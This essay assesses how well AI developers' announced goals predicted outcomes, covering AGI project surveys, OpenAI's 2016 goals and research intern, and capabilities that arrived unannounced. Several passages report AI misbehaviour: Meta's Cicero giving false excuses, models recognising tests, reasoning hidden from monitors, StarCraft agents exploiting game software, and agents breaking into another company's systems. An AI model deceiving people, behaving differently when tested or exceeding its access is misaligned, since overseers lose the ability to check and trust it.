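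Most of the increase came from a wider search. The 2020 team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017. The team therefore raised its count for 2017 from 45 to 70, which means the first list had missed more than a third of the projects. Six of the missed projects had no website in 2017, so no search could have found them. Most of those it missed were small, though, and the first survey seems to have included all the largest ones.

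Fitzgerald and colleagues use "stated goal" to mean the purpose of building AGI, such as curing disease. They counted only explicit statements by a project or its members and ignored the context. They found that 38 projects had humanitarian goals, 26 had intellectual ones and 18 gave no goal (a project could have several). Only three gave profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies. Three companies expressly rejected profit, while others were preparing to sell AGI as a product without calling profit a goal. The team warns that more projects may be seeking profit than these counts show. Companies' announcements may therefore be a fair guide to what they are building but a poor guide to their motives.

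Another 39 projects said they were interested in AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it. Some may have used the term to attract attention. Together with the 72, that makes 111 projects that declared an interest in AGI, and these 39 are about 35% of them.

Even the 72 projects include some very modest efforts. A project counted as active if it had published any update in the previous three years, even a blog post that showed no progress. Thirty projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 13 were inactive by 2020, often because an academic leader had retired or moved to other work.

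### The four largest projects

Four projects had about 50 or more full-time staff: Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland. They shared a strategy of simulating the brain in biological detail, so they were closer to one large attempt than to two. In 2009 Markram told an audience in Oxford that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 Blue Brain published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex the size of a grain of sand. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. Blue Brain ended in 2024 without having simulated a human brain.

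The European Union chose the Human Brain Project as a ten-year flagship in 2013. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction, and the project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared tools for brain research. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed brain atlas, a computing platform and computers modelled on networks of neurons, but no simulated human brain. Many of its scientists were more interested in the brain than in AGI, so it is a somewhat unfair test of projects that aim at AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues included it because they treat a computer copy of a brain as a kind of AGI.

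The other two did much better. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and the company is now part of Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, the month Fitzgerald and colleagues began their main data collection, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Whether either company has built AGI depends on the definition. Fitzgerald and colleagues define it as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and add that a system can be general without being very sophisticated. Today's leading models meet that definition, since one model can debug a program, explain a contract and plan a holiday. By that standard, two of the four largest projects got what they announced. The models don't meet a stricter definition that requires a system to do everything a person can, including cleaning a kitchen.

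Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent also had projects on the list, and all four companies have since released general language models. If we count these as successes, even where a different team built the model, the total is six out of 72, or 8%. All six were either among the four largest projects or part of a very large company. None of the small independent projects appears to have produced a leading general model.

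The 72 projects had roughly the same goal, and a capability arrives as soon as one project succeeds, so the 8% hit rate isn't the probability that AGI would arrive. In 2020, an investor should have been pessimistic about any particular project, but the fact that well-funded groups were trying was still relevant to whether general AI was coming.

### The team that was left off

Google had another large AI team at the time, Google Brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered it but left it out as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". They noted that it had done some AGI research with DeepMind but worked mainly on machine learning.

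In 2017 researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google introduced the *transformer*, a neural network design built mainly to improve translation. GPT-3 and nearly all the leading language models since are transformers. DeepMind and OpenAI therefore reached their goal with a design from Google researchers who, by the survey's criteria, were not trying to build AGI. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

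The survey also excluded projects that worked only on *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. This was sensible because there was far too much deep learning to examine project by project, but it removed most of the work on the method that succeeded. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from such techniques.

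They also searched carefully for AGI projects at seven other technology companies, including Amazon and Alibaba, and found none. Alibaba has since released Qwen, a widely used family of language models. Anthropic was missing because former OpenAI staff founded it only in 2021.

| Project or group | Said it was aiming at AGI | Large resources | Worked on the method that succeeded | Led to a leading general model |
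|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue Brain, Human Brain Project | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google Brain | No, according to the survey | Yes | Yes | Yes, after joining DeepMind |
| Small independent projects | Yes | No | Some did | No |

In this table, resources and method matter more than the announced aim. The aim may still have mattered indirectly. Google had the transformer first, but OpenAI spent heavily on making one much larger, and a company that expects to build AGI has more reason to take that risk. These few cases can't show how much difference the aim made.

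The table also makes forecasting look easier than it was. In 2020 anyone could see which projects aimed at general AI and had money, but experts disagreed about the method. Fitzgerald and colleagues cited researchers who thought deep learning could lead to AGI and others who thought it was fundamentally limited. In 2013, after a long competition, the European Union had chosen to fund brain simulation.

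### OpenAI's four goals of 2016

The four goals that OpenAI published in June 2016 are easier to judge than AGI. They were a way to measure progress, a robot, a language agent, and a single agent that could play many games.

OpenAI set out to measure how well an agent could achieve its user's goal in a wide range of settings, including games, robotics and language tasks, because it needed a way to steer its research. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs, which an agent operated by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Universe did not include robots, and by 2018 OpenAI had replaced it with a collection of old video games. There is still no single accepted measure.

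OpenAI set out to build a general-purpose household robot and made some progress. By October 2019 it had trained a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, though the hand often dropped the cube. By 2021 it had closed its robotics team. Other companies' robots now manage a few chores, but they fall short of general-purpose, so this goal is a miss.

The language agent arrived in stages. In 2016 OpenAI wrote that there were no promising algorithms for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. By late 2022 ChatGPT could hold a conversation and follow many instructions. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says people had already got used to computers that can "converse and think about hard problems". For agents that also act, early 2025 is a better date, which means the goal took about eight and a half years. *An Economy of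 AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes Operator, an agent OpenAI released that January that used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. The following month OpenAI released a research agent that could ask the user to clarify a request before it started.

The games goal is harder to score because OpenAI wanted one agent that could solve any game in its initial measure but never settled on a fixed list of games. The best-known successes used a separate agent for each game. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat the world champions in 2019. In 2020, a DeepMind program beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, but it learned each game separately, so no single agent could play them all.

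General language models have since come closer. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did better on it with two settings changed to let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. So a single general model can make headway in a range of unfamiliar games, though how well it does depends partly on how it is set up. The result is weaker evidence about fast commercial games, where players have to react in a fraction of a second.

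| Goal in 2016 | Outcome by December 2026 | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure of progress across games, robots and language | Tried in part, then dropped | December 2016 | A platform of games and websites |
| A robot that does basic housework | Missed, though some robots manage a few chores | None yet | Robot learning, mostly at other companies |
| An agent that follows complex instructions in ordinary language | Met | Early 2025 | Large language models with further training and tools |
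| One agent for many games | Arguably met | 2026 | General language models with suitable scaffolds |

A strict judge would say OpenAI has met one of its four goals, and a generous judge would say two. None of the goals had a deadline, so the score depends on the date of the assessment. In 2020, after four years, the strict score would have been zero.

OpenAI was right that its projects would help one another. In 2017 it developed a reinforcement learning method on games and simulated robots, and it later used the method to make ChatGPT more helpful. It had also said that the projects were partly meant to develop general learning algorithms. On that view, dropping the robot mattered less than what OpenAI learned from it. But someone who read the list in 2016 could not have told which goal OpenAI would meet and which it would drop.

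### Five levels without dates

In July 2024 OpenAI described five levels of AI: chatbots; "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person; agents; innovators that help with invention; and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. Hadfield and Koh quote the definition of agents as systems that can "spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf".

Two months later OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly shown staff some of the research behind it when they presented the levels. As with AlphaGo, the announcement partly described progress that the public had not yet seen, rather than predicting it.

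OpenAI's levels have no dates, so only their order can be tested. They have overlapped more than their order suggests. By 2026 OpenAI was reporting new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which surely counts as help with invention, while its agents still often needed a person's help with tasks that would take a day. The definition of an agent is also awkward because it refers to how long the system works, and a fast system might do several days of human work in an hour.

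### An intern by September

In October 2025 OpenAI set two goals with dates. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Pachocki planned a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. Altman was more cautious. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him calling both dates "plausible", though he also described the goals as the "core thrust" of the company's research.

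A reporter for The Information called this a "very specific prediction". OpenAI gave specific dates, but "research intern" is a vague term because interns vary in ability, and OpenAI did not name a test or say who would judge the result.

In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements".

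| Date | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system with an intern's abilities that would greatly speed up human research | A fully autonomous system that can run its own research projects |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days | A research system made of many agents |
| September 2026 | A system for well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | An automated researcher that works under human supervision |

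The definition of the intern became clearer over time and somewhat easier to meet. The limit to well-defined tasks matters because much of research is working out what the task should be. But human interns also work under direction, so the limit fits the word "intern" quite well.

The goal for 2028 changed more. In a 2026 post, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI might have "a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem" with its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* contrasts this with the earlier plan for full autonomy. A system could meet the new goal without meeting the old one. The article leaves open whether the reasons for the change were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki gave a social reason, that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

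### How much the intern does alone

OpenAI's staff use the system heavily. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this ratio as more than three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI measured how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

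Other signs are closer to useful work, though each has complications. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers were asking one another for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents did.

The best evidence is how often agents finish a task and how much help they need. OpenAI used an AI system to judge sessions with a clear outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The definition of the intern also includes longer tasks, which take a few days.

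OpenAI published an update on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Progress was fast, but a month after OpenAI announced the intern, agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

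Human direction matters a lot to the claim. Suppose a three-day task is like three one-day tasks in a row, and an agent has a 35% chance of completing each one unaided. It would complete all three without help about 4% of the time (0.35³). Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but a person who corrects the agent once a day could make a very large difference.

None of this shows how the system compares with an actual intern, who would also fail at some tasks and ask for help. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He works for the company, but this is the right comparison. The goal counts as met under the definition OpenAI gave in September. The result is less convincing than Deep Blue's win because OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged the outcome, whereas anyone could see that Kasparov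 had lost.

### Do near goals predict better?

Goals with short deadlines have a better record than the ten-year plans, at least among the cases here.

| Goal | Time allowed | Met on time? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 7 weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI's research intern | 11 months | Yes, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Simon and Newell's four predictions | 10 years | None of the four |
| A model of the human brain | 10 years | No |
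| DARPA's three machines | About 10 years | One at most |
| Japan's inference machine | About 10 years | No, but only a year or so late |

In another near-term prediction, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's systems might make small new discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028. The results on long-standing open problems came in 2026 and were not small, so the prediction was too cautious.

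These cases are famous or recent, so they don't show that near goals nearly always succeed, and there are well-known failures. In October 2016 Elon Musk, one of the four people who had signed OpenAI's goals that June, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla had money, engineers and cars on the road, but it missed the date. Its goal was stricter than building a research assistant, because a car that handles almost every mile can still fail to cross a continent, while an assistant that needs help with half its tasks may still count as one.

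Money doesn't explain the difference between near and distant goals either. OpenAI announced the AI research intern alongside plans to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Human Brain Project and Japan's Fifth Generation received far less, but both were generously funded for their time. A better explanation is that a company with a short deadline usually already has a working method. By October 2025 OpenAI had agents that could write software, and it needed to improve them. Markram would have needed much faster computers and brain measurements that nobody had.

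Announcements about the near future are more reliable partly because they involve less prediction. They are still useful to outsiders, who can't see a laboratory's unreleased systems. But they give only months of warning, and they are easiest to trust when someone outside the company can check the result.

The automated researcher due in March 2028 is a harder test, since OpenAI announced it 29 months ahead. Agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, so the odds of success grew 3.6-fold, from about 0.15 to 1 to 0.54 to 1. If the odds kept growing at that pace for another 17 months, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks unaided by the deadline. This is a rough projection from only two measurements, and researchers may start giving agents harder tasks. Even at 92%, people would still be choosing the agents' tasks. Kahn describes the 2028 system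 as one that could set its own research questions, and success at day-long tasks is weak evidence of that ability.

OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. In the summer of 2026 it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. It says it will slow or stop development again if it can't make the work safe enough. A miss for that reason would be evidence about the company's priorities, not evidence that the capability was out of reach.

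## Which capabilities arrived without being announced?

OpenAI announced its research intern before building it, so that case helps measure the hit rate. To measure coverage, we have to start from capabilities that arrived and look back for an announcement. For each one, we can ask whether its developers were aiming at it, whether anyone foresaw it and how people found it. Language models are a good first case because their developers have often published both their goals and what surprised them.

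### What the developers were trying to do

In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a neural network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). They then used labelled examples to fit a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units. On a standard test, the classifier told favourable sentences about films from unfavourable ones with 91.8% accuracy. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models.

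The researchers intended the network to learn sentiment by predicting characters, although that task has no obvious connection with opinions. They trained it on reviews because the text resembled their tests. They were surprised by how the network stored the information. They had penalised the classifier for using many units, and they noticed that it used very few. Nearly all the network's information about sentiment was in one unit. On a set of longer film reviews, that unit alone gave the right answer 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together.

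In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's team explored whether useful knowledge would appear "as a side effect of language modeling". A laboratory can therefore aim for by-products without choosing which ones it will get.

Google's transformer, from the same year, had a narrower aim. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) tested it mainly on translation. Its English-to-German translations scored 28.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and beat the previous best by more than two points. With little tuning, a small version also worked out the grammar of sentences better than all but one earlier system, and the researchers planned to try images, audio and video. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog that August, Uszkoreit (2017) already recommended the design for understanding language in general.

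The transformer's inventors therefore expected it to have many uses. But one of them, Noam Shazeer, says in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he was "very pleasantly surprised" by how cheaply people could adapt one expensively trained transformer to many different problems. The transformer is a method, not a capability, so it doesn't affect coverage. But anyone who judged it by its original purpose would have missed its most important use.

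OpenAI's aim for GPT-2 was much broader. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French saying and then gives the English. A model that can translate will predict the English words better. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to do such tasks without special training. They tested this by training GPT-2 on about eight million web documents.

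GPT-2 could do many of the tasks, mostly badly. It scored 55 out of 100 on questions about a passage. People score about 89, but GPT-2 still matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. When the researchers added "TL;DR:" to a news article, GPT-2 wrote a rough summary that was barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly.

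GPT-2's ability to translate from French surprised its developers, who had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 500 times less than was usual in research on systems that learn without matched translations. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English. The best of those systems scored 33.5, so GPT-2 was a poor translator, but it did better than expected from so little French.

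GPT-3 is best known for *few-shot learning*, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the user's request. Bowman writes that OpenAI appears to have discovered this ability only after training the model. However, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they trained GPT-3 to test whether few-shot learning improves as models grow. They reasoned that it should, because learning from examples draws on many skills stored in the model's parameters.

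OpenAI was aiming at few-shot learning in GPT-3, even if it didn't know how well it would work. In 2019 its researchers had already given GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences as examples before asking for a translation. This earlier evidence matters because a paper written after an experiment can make a lucky discovery look planned. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions from an instruction alone, 68% with one example and 71.2% with more. It could also use invented words after being given a definition. When researchers defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, it wrote about people who "screeghed at each other".

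### Code from a model built for prose

GPT-3's ability to write computer programs is a better example of a by-product. Chen, Tworek and colleagues recall in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that early tests showed GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from short descriptions. This excited them because OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. Greg Brockman, then the company's chief technology officer, also said that OpenAI did not intend to teach GPT-3 to help with code when it first trained the model.

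*Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a similar account from Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research. Amodei said the company found during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, but learned only from a user's tweet that it could make websites in JavaScript. He said "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

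Language models' ability to write programs was very limited at first. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems by hand, each with tests that a correct program would pass. A version of GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters solved none of them, though the full model was much larger and might have done better. GPT-J, a model from another organisation with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%. About 8% of GPT-J's training text was code from GitHub.

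GPT-3 could write code, although OpenAI wasn't aiming for that when it built the model. Writing code was already a stated goal of the field, since computer scientists had been trying to make programs that write programs since at least the 1960s.

### What users and testers found

Users noticed chain-of-thought reasoning later, only in the months after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Anyone with access could have elicited this reasoning, but they had to know what to ask for.

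GPT-4's knowledge of biological weapons was different, because OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to misuse the model before its release in 2023. OpenAI hadn't aimed to give the model this knowledge, but somebody had foreseen that it might have something like it. Amodei had a similar worry about hacking, that a developer could make a model "very good at like cyberattacks" without knowing it.

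The ability to recognise tests is a more recent by-product that makes models harder to check. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. Developers have good reason not to want this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Bowman had warned in 2023 that more capable models were getting better at recognising the situations they were trained in, and might behave well only in those situations.

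The other, as Pachocki reported, is solving hard problems without written reasoning. OpenAI had tried to protect its ability to monitor that reasoning, so it had foreseen the risk, but the capability still arrived as a by-product.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them, more than half of them first-hand and newly documented. One concerns Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Meta trained Cicero to send messages that matched its plans. A separate filter blocked messages that would hurt its position, so Cicero often went silent when it was about to betray someone. If it had only annoyed an ally and still planned to work with them, it might apologise on the next turn and claim that it hadn't seen their message in time.

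Cicero's excuse for its silence was untrue, but it often worked. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, thought it had picked up the excuse from human players, who often said such things after a silence. Meta had built a model that imitated people and a filter, and together they produced an excuse that nobody had designed.

Most of the other accounts describe surprising ways to reach a goal, so they don't count as new capabilities. In 2016 AlphaGo astonished Go experts with a move that broke the usual rules of good play, but DeepMind had set out to build a program that won. Other researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and the agents' scores rose as hoped. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area where they were in control, so that the game's own software took over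 and fought for them.

The way people set up a test can also hide a capability. Researchers who train simulated robots to walk usually end an attempt as soon as the robot's body drops too low. When one team removed that rule, its humanoid fell over and learned to glide on its hips, with its feet barely touching the ground. The usual rule would have ended the attempt before anyone saw the robot move this way.

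### How many had somebody announced?

The table below includes ten of these capabilities. A risk counts as foreseen if somebody warned of it or tested for it before the capability was well known.

| Capability | Were its developers aiming at it? | Did anyone foresee it? | How did people find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising sentiment, 2017 network | Yes | Yes | Planned test |
| Doing untrained tasks, GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Planned test |
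| Translating from French, GPT-2 | No | Apparently not | Planned test |
| Few-shot learning, GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Planned test |
| Writing simple programs, GPT-3 | No | Apparently not | Developers trying out the model |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-3 | No | Apparently not | Users |
| Making false excuses, Cicero | No | Apparently not | An expert player |
| Advising on biological weapons, GPT-4 | No | Yes, as a risk | Testers looking for dangers |
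| Recognising tests, models of 2025 | No | Yes, as a risk | Testers |
| Solving hard problems without written reasoning, models of 2026 | No | Yes, as a risk | Developers monitoring their models |

The developers' own goals for that particular model covered three of the ten capabilities, or 30%. The definition of a stated goal also includes goals announced by the wider field, which adds translation and programming and raises coverage to 50%. If a goal as broad as "general language ability" counts, coverage is close to 100%.

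OpenAI wanted a general model and got one, but this broad aim did little to help even the people who held it predict particular skills. The researchers who predicted that GPT-2 would learn tasks from the web were still surprised when it translated French. Their colleagues were surprised by GPT-3's ability in Italian and Python.

A broad aim also covers capabilities that didn't arrive. "General language ability" surely includes knowing whether cheese will melt in a fridge, but Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 had special difficulty with questions like this. The model also did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. A forecaster in 2020 who knew only the aim would have had no reason to think a model was more likely to write Python programs than to answer questions about everyday physics sensibly.

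The idea behind GPT-2 was more useful for forecasting than the general aim, because it pointed to tasks that people demonstrate on the web. In 2019 a forecaster could have listed what web pages contain, such as French, computer code, worked solutions to problems and advice on chemistry. That list would have included several of the later surprises, but it would have had no dates and would also have included many skills that models still lacked. The training data can therefore be a better source of candidate capabilities than the announcement.

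### Are these cases chosen for surprise?

The 30% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for AI as a whole. People remember GPT-3's programs because they were unexpected, and Dharna and colleagues chose their accounts for the same reason. An earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), used an open call to gather stories about programs that evolve by trial and selection. It concluded that the number and variety of the stories suggest surprise is common. But a collection of surprises leaves out the experiments that went as expected. If 26 surprises came from 260 projects, 10% of projects had one, but if they came from 26,000, only 0.1% did.

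A list of capabilities that weren't chosen for being surprising would be a fairer sample than the table. The GPT-2 researchers highlighted four tasks (reading comprehension, translation, summarising and answering questions) and reported all the results, including the poor ones. Only translation clearly surprised them, which suggests that surprises are much less common than the table implies.

But lists of standard tests like this one make coverage look too high, whereas collections of surprises make it look too low. Researchers usually test models on tasks their field already wants machines to do, so nearly everything on the list will be someone's stated goal. Nobody had a standard test for chain-of-thought reasoning in June 2020, and translation exercises won't measure a model's knowledge of weapons. There is no good way to work out how far the true figure is from either estimate.

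The selected cases are still good evidence that unannounced capabilities can be important, because programming and step-by-step reasoning became two of the most valuable things that language models do.

### By-products become goals

Both abilities began as by-products, but developers soon started working on them deliberately. Once people discover that a model can do something useful, a laboratory can announce that it is working on that ability.

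| By-product | Discovery | Stated goal | System built for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | By May 2020, inside OpenAI | May 2020, in a public demonstration | Codex, 2021 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Second half of 2020, by users | July 2024 at the latest, in OpenAI's five levels | o1-preview, September 2024 |

OpenAI was already working on code generation by the time the public saw it, so outsiders could hardly have noticed the quick change from surprise to goal. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. That same month, VentureBeat (2020) reported on a demonstration at a Microsoft conference in which an OpenAI model wrote code from English instructions. Datamation described this as one of the "initially unexpected things" that the model could do. But according to WIRED, OpenAI had given the model extra training on code from GitHub. Also in May, OpenAI collected the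 code it would use for Codex from 54 million public projects.

Products followed a year later. Microsoft's *From conversation to code* announced the company's first product features to use GPT-3. These features helped people build apps without knowing how to write code or formulas. Microsoft's *How AI makes developers’ lives easier* dates the first preview of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used Codex, to June 2021. Copilot was soon suggesting about 35% of its regular users' code in popular languages such as Java and Python.

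Deliberate training on code greatly improved performance. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt each, while the GPT-3 model of the same size had solved none. When Chen and colleagues let Codex try each problem 100 times, it solved 70.2% at least once. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 made training faster but gave no better results than training a new model on the code. GPT-3 may have contributed to Codex mainly by showing OpenAI that the project was worth trying.

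This pattern makes later announcements look more predictive than they were. If we start counting in January 2020, AI programming is a surprise that lowers coverage, but if we start in January 2022, it looks like a goal that OpenAI had announced and then achieved. The hit rate also rises, because a laboratory will meet more of its goals if it picks things its models can already partly do. AlphaGo's match and OpenAI's five levels also came after private progress. It is fairer to credit an announcement with the improvement that followed it, which was large for Codex, but not with the original discovery.

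The 2017 network similarly influenced GPT-2, whose developers cited it as evidence that a language model could do particular tasks without special training. They were more inspired by another accident, in which a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages. GPT-3 then built on GPT-2's results. Each stated goal was partly a response to an earlier model's unexpected behavior.

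A by-product becomes a stated goal only if somebody wants it. OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4's knowledge of biological weapons, and laboratories are unlikely to announce a model that is better at recognizing when it is being tested. Unwanted capabilities can therefore stay off the lists of stated goals even after they are widely known.

### Foresight is a separate question

Somebody had foreseen six of the ten capabilities in the table. Developers were aiming at three of those six, and the other three were all risks. A forecaster who read safety researchers' warnings as well as laboratories' goals would have anticipated more of the ten than one who read only the goals.

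People can also know about an aim and still fail to foresee the result. In summer 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict how well the best language models would do on two tests in each of the next four years. Participants had access to experts and plenty of evidence, and could win money for good forecasts. A year later, Steinhardt reported that models had already passed the consensus forecast for 2024. On the test of competition mathematics problems, forecasters had expected a score of about 13% for 2022, and the best model reached about 50%. Bowman adds that in early 2023 GPT-4 beat the consensus for 2025 on the one test for which OpenAI published a result.

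The tests made it obvious that researchers wanted better scores, but the contest's forecasters misjudged how quickly scores would improve. People can learn from such mistakes. CSET noted that the next year's participants came much closer in their forecasts for 2023.

Longer forecasts stayed too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with good forecasting records when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the forecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Researchers had been openly trying to build such a system since 2019.

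Warnings about risks did better in the table partly because they are easier to get right. Steinhardt's forecasters had to give a score for each year, whereas Bowman could warn that models might behave differently during testing without saying when or how often. People have also warned of many dangers that haven't appeared, and nobody has counted those.

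## Was agentic behaviour built on purpose?

Translation and programming are single skills, so it is fairly easy to ask whether a model's developers were aiming at them. Agentic behaviour draws on many skills at once, and people explain it in two opposite ways, each of which fits only part of the history. Some say agency emerged by itself as language models grew, and others say companies built agents because they wanted to sell them.

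| Part of the history | Who aimed at what |
|---|---|
| Agents that learned from scratch by trial and error, mostly before 2019 | Laboratories aimed at general agents and got specialists |
| The ability to model people's goals, which came with text prediction | Developers aimed at general language ability, not at this in particular |
| The conversion of language models into agents, from 2021 | Laboratories and hobbyists aimed at agents and got them |
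| Unwanted conduct by agents | Nobody aimed at it, though researchers foresaw some of it |

### Agents that learned from scratch

For much of the 2010s, researchers who wanted an agent often trained one by reinforcement learning, starting with a system that knew nothing about its task. This produced systems that were each superb at a single game. But, as OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) pointed out, AlphaGo could not play a different board game just from having the rules explained to it.

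OpenAI launched the Universe platform with that post to try to get past this limit. It wanted to train one agent on "any task a human can complete with a computer", so that the agent could use its experience with earlier programs to learn unfamiliar ones quickly. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, said in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that an agent that did well on Universe would be "significantly more intelligent than anything that exists today".

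Games made up most of the platform, but it also included 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a simulated email. In a harder task, the agent had to use a flight's details to find it on a copy of a real booking site. OpenAI expected that later agents might manage a person's email or calendar. This public goal was fairly specific, and it comes close to describing the agents companies sell today.

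The first results were modest. OpenAI's starter agent took an hour to learn the video game Pong and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11 because the game ran so fast. Agents also learned several racing games. Reinforcement learning had trouble with some of the browser tasks, which OpenAI solved by training the agent to copy people.

An agent that starts from scratch acts at random, and it learns only once an attempt earns a reward. If booking a flight takes ten correct clicks in a row and each screen has 20 things to click on, a random agent will succeed about once in ten trillion (20¹⁰) attempts. At a million attempts a second, it would take about four months to succeed once. An agent that already knew enough to get each click right half the time would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Pong is much easier for an agent starting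 from scratch because one side scores a point every few seconds.

Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning researcher, raised another problem at the time. An agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, and outside a simulation these may hurt people. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," she told MIT Technology Review.

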